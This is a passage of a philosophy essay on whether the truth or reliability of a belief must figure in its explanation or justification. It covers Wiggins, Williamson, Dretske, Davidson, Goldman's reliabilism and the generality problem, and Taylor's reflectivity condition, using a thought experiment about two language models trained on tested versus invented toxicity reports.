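The Oxford philosopher David Wiggins described a kind of explanation that relies on the belief being true. His example is the belief that 7 + 5 = 12. Given the rules for counting and adding, there is nothing else to think, so people who understand the rules think it. Wiggins called this a vindicatory explanation, because accepting it means accepting that the belief is true. In his 1987 essay *Truth, and Truth as Predicated of Moral Judgements*, he hoped that some moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is unjust, could be explained this way too.

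Wiggins wanted to explain agreement in particular. He held that if a claim is true, people will tend to converge on it in favourable conditions, and that the best explanation of their convergence will involve its truth. Suppose that ten students each work out 7 + 5 alone and all answer 12. If they had been guessing among ten equally likely answers, the chance of all ten agreeing would have been ten times (1/10)¹⁰, or one in a billion. We could explain each answer separately by listing what that student did, but this would not explain why the answers agree. They agree because all ten students followed the rules of addition, and those rules give 12.

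People can also agree for other reasons. Ten students who copied the same misprinted table would all give the same wrong answer, and a thousand models trained on the firm's invented reports might all answer "toxic". Agreement is a sign of truth only to the extent that people reached it independently. *Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals* (2022) doubts on other grounds that convergence is a mark of truth. It proposes instead that a claim can be true or false only if different speakers can attach the same sense to it and know that they are doing so.

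Sociologists of science reply more directly that there usually was something else to think. In what Kusch calls Bloor's "optimistic induction", historians have always found competitors to past scientific theories, so competitors to today's theories will probably appear too. Bloor also holds that when people protect part of their knowledge from revision and call it self-evident, its self-evidence is their justification for protecting it, not the cause. The induction is good evidence that people can think otherwise, but Wiggins needs only the claim that they cannot do so without making a mistake or missing some evidence. The electron is a fairly good case for him today, but it was a weaker one while the physicists were still arguing over each other's measurements. Arithmetic is his best case, but it may not be typical of the beliefs that historians want to explain.

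### Williamson's burglar

Timothy Williamson probably gives the best argument that a state involving truth can explain more than one that does not. In the debate *Should Knowledge Come First?* (2014) he argues that philosophers should start from knowledge and not expect to analyse it into belief, truth and some further conditions. If knowledge is a state in its own right, it should be useful in explanations. His example, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although the risk of being caught grows the longer he stays. Williamson's explanation is that the burglar stayed because he knew there was a diamond in the house.

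Williamson thinks it would be a worse explanation to say that the burglar truly believed, rather than knew, that there was a diamond in the house. Someone might have told him that it was under the bed when it was in a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would then be true, but he would probably give it up and leave once he had looked under the bed. Knowledge does not rest on a false premise in this way, so a burglar who knows there is a diamond is more likely to keep looking.

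The comparison does show that knowledge explains the burglar's persistence better than true belief does. But his persistence depends on how easily his search could undermine his belief, and a belief can be hard to undermine without being knowledge. A second burglar might search a house because a trusted friend has confidently told him that there is a diamond somewhere in it. The friend made this up, and there is no diamond. An empty drawer gives this burglar no reason to stop, because as far as he knows the diamond could be in the next one. He may well search longer than the burglar who knows there is a diamond, since that burglar might find it and leave.

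A defender of Williamson could answer that across many burglaries, knowing will still predict a long search better than merely believing, and that one short word is a better explanation than a list of details about each burglar's informants. This reply has some force, but "he was sure of it, and nothing he was likely to find would change his mind" is also short, and it also explains why a burglar would search a house with no diamond. Knowledge has a clearer advantage when the outcome depends on the house as well as the man. Both burglars were confident, so confidence can't explain why only one of them left with a diamond.

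The example also concerns an action, whereas step 2 is about explaining a belief. The nearest equivalent question for beliefs is why someone has kept a belief through further inquiry. Suppose that, in both the tested world and the invented world, independent laboratories test the compound and developers train the two models further on the results. The first model would probably keep answering "toxic", and the second would probably change its answer. The fact that the original reports tracked toxicity helps explain why the first model's belief lasted, but it wasn't needed to explain why training on those reports led the model to answer "toxic".

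### The argument from content

Another argument for step 2 is that we can't assume, as the arguments so far do, that we know which belief we are explaining. A belief that a compound is toxic is an internal state, and something must make that state about toxicity rather than, for example, bitterness. If a state gets its content (what it represents) from a connection with the facts, then calling it a belief that p already assumes that some tracking has taken place.

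Fred Dretske developed one theory of this connection in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a dog learns to run to the door when its owner's car approaches. At first, some state in the dog's brain occurs only when that car is near. Running to the door brings a reward, so the state comes to control the running because of what it indicated. Dretske says that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the owner's car, and that this function gives it its content. If a neighbour later buys the same model of car, the state will also occur when the neighbour drives up, and the dog will be mistaken.

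If the neighbour drives past three times a day and the owner only once, the dog is now wrong three times out of four. On Dretske's theory, its state can still represent the owner's car, at least until further learning changes its function, because what matters is what the state indicated during the original learning. To explain why the dog ran to the door today, we have to assume that the sound of the engine was reliably connected with the owner's car in the past, but not that it is good evidence now.

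Ruth Millikan, a philosopher whose theory also relies on history, requires even less. She looks at how other parts of a system, or other animals, use a signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. Most slaps may be false alarms. The signal only has to have been right often enough for the practice to persist, which could be quite rarely if diving needlessly does little harm and ignoring a real warning can be fatal.

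Donald Davidson studied the content of beliefs by considering how an interpreter works out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time. In his example, you and a friend watch a ketch sail by, and your friend admires the handsome "yawl". The two kinds of boat look similar but differ in the position of the smaller mast. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using the word differently from you than to have misjudged the mast's position. Davidson concluded that we can interpret people only by taking them to be right about most things, a rule that philosophers call the principle of charity. He thought we need this rule even to attribute mistakes, because the less someone gets right about the Earth, the less reason we have to say that it is the Earth he believes to be flat.

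Charity by itself requires only that the speaker be right by the interpreter's standards. Davidson gave further arguments that most of anyone's beliefs must really be true, but many philosophers reject those arguments. Some follow Richard Grandy in replacing charity with a "principle of humanity", which tells the interpreter to attribute the beliefs that a person in the speaker's position would naturally form, including natural mistakes. Other philosophers think that a state's content depends only on how it interacts with other states, and they would reject the argument from content altogether.

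Even if one of these theories is right, it supports a requirement on many of a system's past or present states, not on the single belief being explained. Suppose that charity required 90% of a person's beliefs to be true (Davidson gave no figure). Someone with 10,000 beliefs could then hold 1,000 false ones, and any given belief could be among them. The same applies to the model in the invented world, if it has beliefs at all. Its training text includes many accurate sentences about arsenic, cyanide and other poisons, whose writers applied the word "toxic" to things that really are toxic. This connects the model's use of the word with toxicity, so it can have a false belief about the toxicity of the firm's compound. If firms had made up every report of poisoning, it would be much less clear that the model had any belief about toxicity.

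The version of step 2 that is still defensible depends on a theory of content like Dretske's or Davidson's. It says that we can explain a state as the belief that p only if enough of the believer's other states, or enough earlier uses of the concepts involved, were suitably connected with the facts. A historian of bloodletting can meet this condition and still hold that the recoveries were worthless as evidence. She has to assume that physicians could usually recognise a fever, a vein and a patient who had recovered, or she would have no grounds for saying their belief was about bloodletting.

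## The view that reliability justifies a belief but need not appear in its explanation

Reliabilists think that a usually accurate way of forming beliefs can justify those beliefs even if no one has measured its accuracy. Physicians, for example, could usually recognise a fever long before anyone measured how often they were right. Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version of this view, process reliabilism, in his 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?*. He wanted to say what makes a belief justified without relying on words like "reasonable", which already imply a judgement about justification, but he allowed psychological terms such as "belief" and "memory", along with "truth" and "causation".

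In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arthur has justified beliefs that together entail a further claim, but he believes that claim only because he hopes it is true. His belief is unjustified even though he has good grounds for it, because it came from wishful thinking. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

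Inference needs a separate rule, because even perfect reasoning can reach false conclusions from false premises. Goldman required that the premises be justified and that the inference be conditionally reliable, meaning it mostly yields true conclusions when its premises are true. The premises may come from earlier inferences, but the chain eventually ends in processes like perception, which do not start from other beliefs.

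Goldman left open whether someone with a justified belief knows that it is justified or can give a justification for it. A child who sees rain through the window is justified in believing that it is raining, although she could not argue that eyesight is reliable.

Step 2 of the regress objection requires someone to show that the evidence tracks the truth. Reliabilists require only that the evidence does track the truth, and they require this for the belief to be justified, not for it to be explained. Step 3 then no longer applies, because a further belief was needed only to show the tracking. The child's belief is justified because her eyes work, and "she saw the rain" explains why she holds it whether or not anyone has tested her eyes.

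Goldman's condition is reliability, which differs from tracking. The toxicologist who calls every compound in a family toxic is right 95% of the time, so process reliabilism seems to count his beliefs as justified, although his verdicts do not vary with the facts. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can add a tracking condition. Adding one does not change the answer to the regress, since a process can meet either condition without anyone having shown that it does.

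### Believers who cannot vouch for their own reliability

In 1980 Laurence BonJour objected that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. He imagined a man, Norman, with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence either way about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. No image or feeling comes with the belief. BonJour thought the belief was clearly unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it.

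We could rule out Norman's belief by requiring him to have reasons for thinking his power reliable. But this would bring back much of the original step 2, and the child at the window would fail the same test. Reliabilists have therefore looked for a way to exclude Norman's belief without requiring believers to have such reasons.

Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief starts out justified but is then defeated, meaning that something else Norman has access to takes the justification away. For example, suppose Alice sees a red vase in good light, and a friend tells her that it is a white vase under a red lamp. Her belief that the vase is red seems to lose its justification even if the friend is wrong. It is harder to say what defeats Norman's belief, because BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence against clairvoyance. Goldman would have to argue that having no evidence for such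 an unusual power gives Norman a reason to doubt it.

In 1992 Goldman gave a different reply, proposing that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on how well they have seen each method work. Clairvoyance resembles methods on most people's bad list, so they judge Norman unjustified even after hearing that his power is reliable. This may well explain our reaction to the story, but it doesn't show whether the reaction is correct.

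Jack Lyons adds the condition that a belief that doesn't come from inference is justified only if it comes from what he calls a primal system. Such a system works without any reasoning that the believer can observe, and it develops through learning together with innate constraints. Eyesight is one example. Lyons thinks that readers imagine Norman acquiring his power suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank, in which case it is not a primal system. His reply has the advantage that the condition concerns the belief's history, not what the believer can say in its defence. It also plausibly implies that a Norman who had grown up using clairvoyance alongside his other senses would be much more like the child at the window.

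In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Robert Brandom imagines an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec from Aztec fragments by looking at them, though she can't say what features she is responding to. Unlike Norman, she distrusts her ability, and she always runs chemical and microscopic tests before publishing. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her first impressions are usually right. Brandom thinks that when the tests confirm one of these impressions, her colleagues can reasonably say that she already knew.

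Brandom accepted that reliability can turn a true belief into knowledge in such a case, but thought that such cases must be exceptions. He doubted that we could make sense of a community of believers who could never offer reasons for anything. Zalabardo (2017) replies in *Inferentialism and knowledge* that people can have a reason to offer and still lack a good one. In one of his examples, someone sees a neighbour drinking from a glass and correctly believes that it contains water, but only because he thinks she never drinks alcohol. In fact she drinks heavily, and this is her first glass of water in years. His reason is false, so it can't turn his belief into knowledge.

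In the pottery case, suppose a second expert is equally reliable and confidently explains her judgments by saying that Toltec fragments are thicker, which is untrue. If she knows which fragments are Toltec, it must be because she identifies them reliably, since the reason she gives is false. Cases like hers could be common even if believers with no reasons at all are rare. Even if Brandom is right that a community must be able to give reasons for some of its beliefs, it doesn't follow that every belief needs reasons, which is what step 2 would require.

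### Social causes and reliable science

If a believer need not know what makes her reliable, the causes could include things no one would offer as a reason. Papineau (1988), in *Does the Sociology of Science Discredit Science?*, used this point to defend both science and the sociologists who study it. Sociologists had found that political and professional interests influenced even successful scientists. Papineau argued that this finding discredits science only on what he called a Cartesian theory of knowledge, which requires a justified belief to rest on good reasons that the believer is conscious of.

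In Kusch's reconstruction, Papineau argues that Cartesians treat reason as more basic than truth, so that "truth" is just a name for whatever picture of the world reason leads us to. They also define rationality as the way scientists think, but their conception of rational thought leaves no place for social interests. If scientists' thinking turns out to include such interests, Cartesians have to conclude that the sociologists have discredited science. Reliabilists treat truth as more basic. They consider a way of thinking good if it leads to a high proportion of true beliefs, which social interests may or may not prevent. Papineau thought science would be unreliable if social factors alone produced its beliefs, but that the case studies had not shown that they did.

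Many Cartesians would reject the definition of rationality in this argument. Descartes thought he could find the right standards by reflection and then use them to criticise the science of his day. A Cartesian of this kind could say that the scientists in the case studies reasoned badly, but would still have to call their beliefs unjustified to the extent that interests had taken the place of reasons. A reliabilist can wait to judge whether the beliefs were justified until it is clear how the interests affected the reliability of the scientists' reasoning.

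For example, suppose 80 of a laboratory's 100 results are correct. An ambitious rival laboratory, hoping to embarrass it, repeats all 100 experiments, exposes 15 of the 20 errors and confirms every correct result. Of the 85 results that survive, 80 are correct, or about 94%. The rival's ambition was no reason to believe any of these results, but it made the process that produced them more reliable. If the same ambition had led the two laboratories to approve each other's work, only 80% of the approved results would have been correct. So a sociologist who finds that ambition influenced a field has not yet found evidence for or against the field's reliability.

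In *Science and Truth*, Papineau also argues that reliability is a more sensible standard for knowledge than certainty. He thinks most twentieth-century philosophers of science set the standard so high that even naive sceptical arguments could defeat them.

Tim Lewens used reliabilism to show how beliefs with the same kind of cause can differ in justification. In his Ames room case, one person looks into an ordinary room and another is deceived by a distorted room. The same neurological explanation covers both, but Lewens holds that only the first person's belief is justified.

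He makes a similar point about testimony, which is reliable only if enough of the people around the listener tell the truth. Suppose a traveller believes informants who scratch their noses while speaking. In one town, 95% of the people who do this are telling the truth, but in the next town only 20% are. In each town, someone scratches their nose while giving the traveller the same directions to the station, and he believes them for the same reason. A reliabilist can say that his belief is justified in the first town and unjustified in the second, though a psychologist would explain both beliefs in the same way.

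The traveller is a better example than the Ames room. Ames rooms are rare, and people who judge the shape of a room by looking at it are nearly always right. Most of us would say that the person looking into the Ames room has a justified but false belief. To call it unjustified, Lewens has to assess how well people judge the shapes of Ames rooms in particular, and he needs a reason for describing the process so narrowly.

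### Which process produced the model's answer?

The same difficulty arises for the models in the tested world and the invented world, which have the same weights and run the same computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most reliabilists consider only processes inside the believer's own head. If we consider only the processes inside the models, they are almost equally reliable, because the rest of their training text is the same and we can suppose the rest of the facts are too. A model that answered 9,000 of 10,000 factual questions correctly in the tested world would answer 8,999 correctly in the invented one. On this version of reliabilism, either both beliefs about the compound are justified or neither is.

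Sanford Goldberg's version can distinguish them. He argues that whether a listener is justified in believing what someone tells her depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed the belief. He imagines an informant whose own observation is slightly less reliable than justification requires. Even if the listener handles the testimony well, her belief is unjustified too. If we extend this view, the chemists' tests and the firm's invention count as part of the process that formed the models' beliefs, and only the model in the tested world has a justified belief.

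Juan Comesaña proposes a compromise in reply to the demon thought experiment. He thinks "her belief is justified" can mean that the process is reliable either in our world or in hers, so the demon's victims are justified in one sense and unjustified in the other. Someone in the tested world could likewise say that learning from such reports is reliable in her own world, and that the model in the invented world is justified in that sense. But someone in the invented world who has to decide how to store the compound will care more about whether the process is reliable there.

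Goldberg tells us whose processes to include, but not how broadly to describe them. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it in 1998 with an example. Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. We could describe the process that produced his belief as perception, as vision, or as visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each description covers a different set of beliefs, and the proportion of true beliefs may differ between sets. A reliabilist has to say which proportion determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

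The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that the model in the invented world has the following record:

| How we describe what the model is doing | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| Answering a factual question from its training | 90% |
| Answering a question about whether a compound is toxic | 70% |
| Answering a question about a compound for which one firm wrote every report | 20% |

All three descriptions fit the model's answer that the compound is toxic. If justification requires a process that is right at least 80% of the time, the belief is justified under the broadest description and unjustified under the other two. We could also narrow the description to questions about this one compound, where the model is right 0% of the time. But if we always did that, a belief would count as reliably formed, and so justified, exactly when it was true.

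James Beebe starts with the broadest description of how the believer processes information and divides it only where a division makes a statistical difference. Under his rule, the 90% figure would be too broad here, because accuracy falls to 70% for questions about toxicity and to 20% where one firm wrote all the reports. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that a rule like this may always keep dividing until it reaches the single belief. Lyons uses only the details of the processing and the psychological variables that affect it, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. Who wrote the reports would then matter only if the model processed the firm's reports differently, so he gives both models the same description.

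Other reliabilists start from how people ordinarily describe the way a belief is formed. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people asked to name an object overwhelmingly choose a middle level of generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one study, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object. Olsson suggests that people describe belief-forming processes in a similar way. Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions. The viewers tended to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters reached them, and their estimates of the characters' reliability correlated with their judgements about whether the beliefs were justified. This is good evidence about how people assess each other, but it helps less with the two models, since "it learned that from published reports" would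 be a natural description of both.

Goldman has more recently answered that we often recognise a reliable process without being able to specify it. In his example, Geraldine makes more than 80% of her basketball shots, and her friend Henry can see that she has a reliable technique without being able to describe it in detail. This seems right when the possible descriptions of a process all make it equally reliable. But if Geraldine makes only 20% of her shots from the left corner, Henry has to decide which figure matters when she shoots from there. If he is betting on the shot, he should use the lower one. Similarly, someone deciding whether to handle the compound should use the model's 20% record on compounds with a single source, if she knows about it. That is good advice, but it doesn't establish whether the model's belief is justified.

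### Does reliability depend on local standards?

Kusch thinks the generality problem undermines Lewens's use of reliabilism against the Strong Programme. David Bloor had written that there are no absolute proofs that one scientific theory is better than another, only "locally credible reasons". Lewens replied that standards can be reliable even if we can't show that they are. Kusch answers that reliability depends on which set of cases we choose to count, so it is not a natural fact.

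Kusch adapts an example from Goldman and Brandom. Jones looks from a distance at a façade, a painted front that looks just like a barn, and believes that it is a barn. His county has ten barns and only this one façade, so his method is right in 10 cases out of 11. The surrounding province has ten barns and ninety façades, so there the method is right in only 10 cases out of 100. In the state as a whole, barns outnumber façades again. Kusch concludes that reliability is a measure that "needs a human calibration".

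Zalabardo, responding to Brandom's version, in which the viewer is looking at a real barn, thinks there is a principled way to choose. If Jones were looking at a real barn, a façade elsewhere would matter because he might have been standing in front of it instead, so each façade should count according to how likely that was. A façade down the road counts for a lot, and one a thousand miles away for almost nothing. He measures the effect by the probability that Jones would not believe in a barn if none were there:

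P(no belief | no barn) = P(no belief | façade) × P(façade | no barn) + P(no belief | empty place) × P(empty place | no barn).

Suppose that Jones sees through 5% of façades and correctly recognises 99% of empty places. Weighting the barnless places where he might have been by how likely he was to be there avoids having to draw a border around the county. If façades make up 80% of the weighted total, he correctly recognises 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 24%, of barnless places as barnless. If façades make up only 2%, he recognises about 97%.

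But we still have to decide which facts about Jones to hold fixed when working out where he might have been. The probabilities differ if we take it as given that he never leaves his farm. Sherrilyn Roush raised a similar problem and gave the example of a palaeontologist who knows that a certain dinosaur ate plants. If we hold fixed only how the world generally works, the palaeontologist might have become a carpenter and never formed any belief about the dinosaur.

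Zalabardo prefers to hold only the laws of nature fixed and to divide the probability that someone believes a claim if it is true by the probability that she believes it if it is false. Suppose these probabilities would be 95% and 5% for a palaeontologist studying the dinosaur, and that she had only a one in a thousand chance of becoming one, whatever the dinosaur ate. Taking that chance into account, the probabilities fall to 0.095% and 0.005%, but their ratio is still 19. This solves Roush's problem, since the palaeontologist's other possible careers reduce both probabilities by the same factor. It doesn't solve the problem for Jones, because the other places he might have been mainly affect his chance of believing in a barn that isn't there.

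So Kusch is right that calling a method reliable implies some range of cases. This is a point about reliability itself, not only about how we find out about it. But it doesn't make reliability depend on what a community believes. Once we have chosen the county, Jones's method is right in 10 cases out of 11 even if everyone there thinks that every barn is a façade. Similarly, a passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and no one's standards settle either speed. Lewens can therefore restate his claim as one about how reliable a method is across a particular range of cases. His choice of range will matter only if different ranges give different answers, as they do with the façades.

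Bloor's remark about proof mainly concerns how we can know which methods are reliable. We have to judge them by our own methods and standards, and another community might judge differently. This could make us less confident in our judgements, but it doesn't change how often the methods are right.

In *Realism, Reliabilism, and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, Kochan (2008) defends a reliabilism that gives society a larger role. He holds that all scientific facts result from both natural and social causes, and that reliabilism is compatible with the symmetry principle. Kusch worries that this blurs the difference between the world and our knowledge of it. If social causes help make a method reliable, they affect more than our knowledge of its reliability. But Kochan also wants to preserve the difference between seeming reliable and being reliable. If he can,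 a community may be wrong about its own methods, and a method's reliability can still justify a belief even if no one has shown that the method is reliable.

Someone who calls another person's belief justified has to take a view about reliability. The pottery expert's colleagues could do this because they had compared her first impressions with the test results. She could make the same comparison, but she would have to trust her memory of those impressions and her reading of the results.

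## The view that a believer who reflects must count its own sources reliable

The pottery expert could identify fragments for years without asking whether she was any good at it. Once she asks, she has to rely on her memory and the laboratory results, and she can hardly do that while believing that both are worthless. Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the mathematics of artificial agents, generalized this point. She called a believer reflective if it can ask, at least once, why one of its own beliefs is likely to be correct. She held that such a believer must regard each of its beliefs as coming from something that systematically produces true ones.

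This reflectivity condition restores part of what reliabilists removed from step 2 of the regress objection. They require only that a process be reliable. Taylor adds that anyone who thinks about the process must also take it to be reliable, though she need not prove it. The condition also suggests amending step 4, which says that each further belief needs explaining in the same way. Suppose the expert believes that her perception, memory and reasoning are generally reliable. She used those same faculties to reach that belief, so it already covers its own sources, and she doesn't need another belief about a further source.

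In Taylor's example, she believes there is a plate on her desk because she sees it. If she asks why seeing it is a good reason, she can answer that her visual system's function is to inform her about nearby objects and that it is working well. Her evidence that it works well is that her senses together present a coherent world with few anomalies. But to check this she has to remember what her senses presented before, and any test of her memory would use some other part of her mind.

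Taylor used the example to argue for a broader thesis, that every claim about what is the case depends on some claim about what ought to be. If her eyes have the function of informing her, then they ought to inform her. Terence Cuneo had used a similar argument to defend objective moral facts, but Taylor's "ought" means much less than a moral "ought". In her sense, an agent thinks it ought to do something when doing it is one of the agent's targets, roughly as a thermostat has a target temperature. A mathematician who believes she has checked a proof must at least have been trying to read its symbols correctly. Some critics thought this amounted to little more than "if you want accurate beliefs, check your proofs". Even if they are right, the reflectivity condition still holds, because it concerns what a believer takes to be reliable and can be stated without the word "ought".

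### What the probability argument proves

Taylor argued that the reflectivity condition is a requirement of coherence, and supported this with a short argument from probability. Let X be any claim, and let R be a report from the believer's own mind that X is true. Suppose the believer thinks that R was certain to occur whether or not X is true, so that P(R|X) and P(R|not-X) are both 1. By Bayes' theorem,

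P(X|R) = P(R|X)P(X) / [P(R|X)P(X) + P(R|not-X)P(not-X)] = P(X) / [P(X) + P(not-X)] = P(X).

If she gave X a probability of 0.5 before the report, and thinks the report was certain to occur whether or not X was true, she must still give X a probability of 0.5 afterwards. She cannot consistently become certain of X. The same is true if the report had a 30% chance of occurring either way, because the 0.3 cancels in Bayes' theorem.

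The argument also lets us work out how much someone trusts a source from how much its reports change her confidence. If a report raises her confidence in X from 50% to 95%, she is treating the report as 19 times as likely if X is true as if X is false. If it raises her confidence from 50% to complete certainty, she must think the report had no chance of occurring if X were false.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish the full reflectivity condition, because it applies only to someone who has a view about how likely the report was. A critic pointed out that a believer can assign probabilities to a limited range of claims, such as those about plates and weather, and none to claims about her own mind. This breaks no law of probability. The child who sees rain through the window has probably never considered how likely she would be to see rain if there were none.

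The argument is also about tracking, while the reflectivity condition is about reliability. Suppose the toxicologist who calls every compound in a family toxic knows that 95% of them are. He can admit that he would have given the same verdict on a harmless compound, yet remain 95% confident that this one is toxic and expect 95% of his verdicts to be correct. He therefore satisfies the condition, even though he regards his verdicts as worthless evidence and cannot become more confident by hearing himself give one.

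Probability theory supports a condition closer to Taylor's. Suppose someone can list 1,000 of her beliefs and holds each with 95% confidence. The number she expects to be true is the sum of those probabilities, 950, regardless of how the beliefs depend on one another. So she can't coherently expect most of them to be false. This calculation requires her to think about her beliefs as a group, but not about where they came from. Like the argument from Bayes' theorem, it concerns only what she expects, so someone who has trusted a firm's invented reports can satisfy both conditions.

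### Beliefs that undermine themselves

Taylor also described how a set of beliefs can fail the condition from within. She took the word "ratify" from decision theory, where it applies to choices. Suppose an agent must press a left or a right button, and its reward equals the probability it had given to pressing the other one. If it gave a 30% chance to pressing left, the reward is 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. An agent that looks only at the effects of each action will then press left for certain, so its estimate of 30% was wrong. Only an estimate of 50% can be correct, because both buttons then give the same reward and the agent can choose by tossing a coin.

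Similarly, a set of beliefs fails to ratify itself if it implies that its own origins make it untrustworthy. An example is someone who traces his optimism to a gene that has no connection with how things turn out. Taylor gives the example of Beth, a psychologist whose theory has the same problem. Beth believes that humans are stimulus-response machines shaped by reward, and that such machines cannot reason about representations of the world. Her theory therefore implies that she can't either. Yet the theory is itself a representation of what people are like, and she presents it as a conclusion she reached by reasoning.

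Phyllis has studied physics and believes that it explains everything, so she sees no need for minds and concludes that there are none. If someone asks why she accepts physics, she will mention physicists who made observations, theorists who worked out the consequences, and books that she read and understood, but her view that there are no minds implies that none of this happened.

These cases involve two different faults, contradiction and lack of support. Beth's theory is consistent, since a creature that cannot reason could exist and could happen to produce a sentence that describes it correctly. Beth contradicts herself only if she adds that she reached the theory by reasoning about the world. If she drops that claim, her beliefs are consistent, but she loses her support for the theory and needs to find other support.

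Phyllis is in a worse position. "There are no minds" is not a contradiction either, and was presumably true of the Earth four billion years ago. But believing something seems to require a mind, so if Phyllis believes that there are no minds, her belief is false. She would have to explain how anything like knowledge of physics could exist without observers or thinkers. Taylor allowed that this might be possible, though difficult. She also noted that Phyllis could more easily say that minds exist but that physics determines what they do.

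Another of Taylor's characters, Valerie, thinks that there are objective moral truths, that past societies mostly got them terribly wrong, and that moral beliefs show no tendency to improve. Yet she adopts the moral beliefs of her own society. Her beliefs could all be true, because hers could be one of the few societies that got morality right. But suppose she thinks that only about one society in twenty gets it right. Unless she has further evidence about her own society, she should give its morality a 5% chance of being right, so her confidence in it is unsupported.

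Larry, a blogger, decides that lying on his own blog will do no great harm because there is enough honesty on other blogs. He therefore expects about 90% of what he posts to be false. He believes that other bloggers think much as he does. If so, they will have reached the same decision, and most of what he has been reading on their blogs is false too. The more similar the bloggers are, the more serious this problem is. Taylor made the same argument about a mathematician tempted by fraud. A critic replied that hardly any past mathematicians would have reasoned this way, so one person's decision is poor evidence about theirs. The critic added that other people can check a proof, which protects mathematics better than its authors' honesty does.

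Some critics thought that losing support was not a fault in itself. One of them argued that a random origin makes a belief neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because it gives no reason to think the belief true or false. Taylor answered with a random number generator that gives the mass of the Sun as 1.6 × 10⁴³ kilograms (the actual mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms). We should expect the generator's figure to be wrong, since it could only be right by accident. Her answer is right about the Sun because so many possible figures are wrong. But if a coin toss decides whether I say that my neighbour is at home, I may well be right. When a source turns out to have no connection with the facts, its report no longer counts as evidence, and the believer is left with the probability her other evidence supports. That probability is usually very low for an exact figure but may be high for the answer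 to a yes-or-no question.

Taylor also argued that a set of beliefs that fails to ratify itself cannot be trustworthy, because if it were, we should believe its implication that it is not trustworthy. This argument works if a trustworthy set must contain no errors, but not if it only has to be mostly true. A pessimist might have 99 true beliefs and one false one, that most of his beliefs are false. His beliefs fail to ratify themselves, yet a friend could safely rely on nearly all of them. The pessimist himself has to give something up, and his pessimism would be the best choice.

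Ratifying itself also doesn't make a set of beliefs likely to be true. Taylor conceded that someone who believes that all his beliefs, including this one, come from divine revelation may be perfectly consistent on this point. The models in the tested world and the invented world are another example. Suppose both represent their training text as mostly accurate. Because they have the same weights, either both sets of beliefs ratify themselves or neither does, but only one model is right about the compound.

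### Cats, theorem provers and the visual cortex

Many believers never reflect in Taylor's sense. A cat finds its way around the furniture without considering whether its eyes are reliable. A theorem prover, a program that derives theorems from axioms, can produce correct results about arithmetic without any view of where its axioms came from. Critics offered both as examples of systems whose states can be accurate without any belief about the reliability of those states.

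Taylor replied that she never meant her condition to cover cats and theorem provers. It applies to people who reason about them, such as a mathematician who has to check that a program really follows the axioms to know whether to trust it. She also argued that if we describe the cat as having beliefs, we should say it takes its vision to be informative, since otherwise it would not steer by what it sees. The critics thought that beliefs ascribed so freely could be ascribed to a rock. Unlike a rock, a cat changes course when it sees a chair. This shows that the cat relies on its eyes, but relying on them is different from believing that they are reliable.

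One critic argued that the condition is too strong even for human beings, because most people hold mostly accurate beliefs and rarely think about how they formed them. If the condition applies only when someone does think about this, it cannot explain why ordinary beliefs are accurate or why people hold them.

Another critic objected that an explanation of a belief is not part of the belief. The critic pointed out that people two hundred years ago knew there were plates on their tables, although nobody then knew much about the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes visual information. Taylor answered that her critic did know about the visual cortex. She argued that someone who thinks her visual cortex produced her impression of a plate, and also thinks it is giving her false information, ought to reconsider whether there is a plate.

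This answer is convincing, but it supports a weaker condition than the one Taylor started with. It shows that a believer should not think her sources unreliable while she goes on trusting them, but not that she must believe they are reliable. The child at the window meets the weaker condition because she has no opinion about her eyes. A believer needs the positive belief only when she asks whether a source is reliable and then keeps relying on it. She could suspend judgement about the source at that point, but she would struggle to explain why she still held the beliefs it gave her.

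Beth's defenders replied instead that a theory should be judged by its own account of belief. Beth could readily say that she wrote her whole book, including the sentence in which she says so, by responding to one stimulus after another. One critic compared her to someone who denies that there is a separate mental realm. A dualist, who thinks that beliefs exist only in such a realm, will object that this person cannot then believe there isn't one. But this person thinks that beliefs are brain states, so she can answer the objection. Another critic gave the example of a fallibilist, who says that we can never be certain of anything. If he says he thinks this is true, an opponent will accuse him of contradicting himself, but he can believe something without being certain of it.

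Taylor compared this defence of Beth to building an obviously unstable tower and insisting that it is self-supporting in some special sense. She accepted that self-ratification is a trivial requirement if nothing else constrains a theory. The requirement matters once the theory also claims to describe people accurately, as Beth's does.

The fallibilist and the person who denies a mental realm can both explain how someone could come to hold their views for good reasons. Beth needs such an explanation too, and she may have one. Training can shape a system through its errors alone until its outputs match many facts, as it does with language models, and Beth could say that rewards from teachers and colleagues shaped her in the same way. But then her responses depend on what people are really like, so a stimulus-response machine may be able to represent the world after all. She can save her theory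 by dropping the claim that such a machine can't, which is what made the theory self-undermining. Critics noted that real behaviourists often held views closer to this milder version.

One critic suspected that a theory is better without any claim to its own reliability, and cited Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lewis and Anscombe

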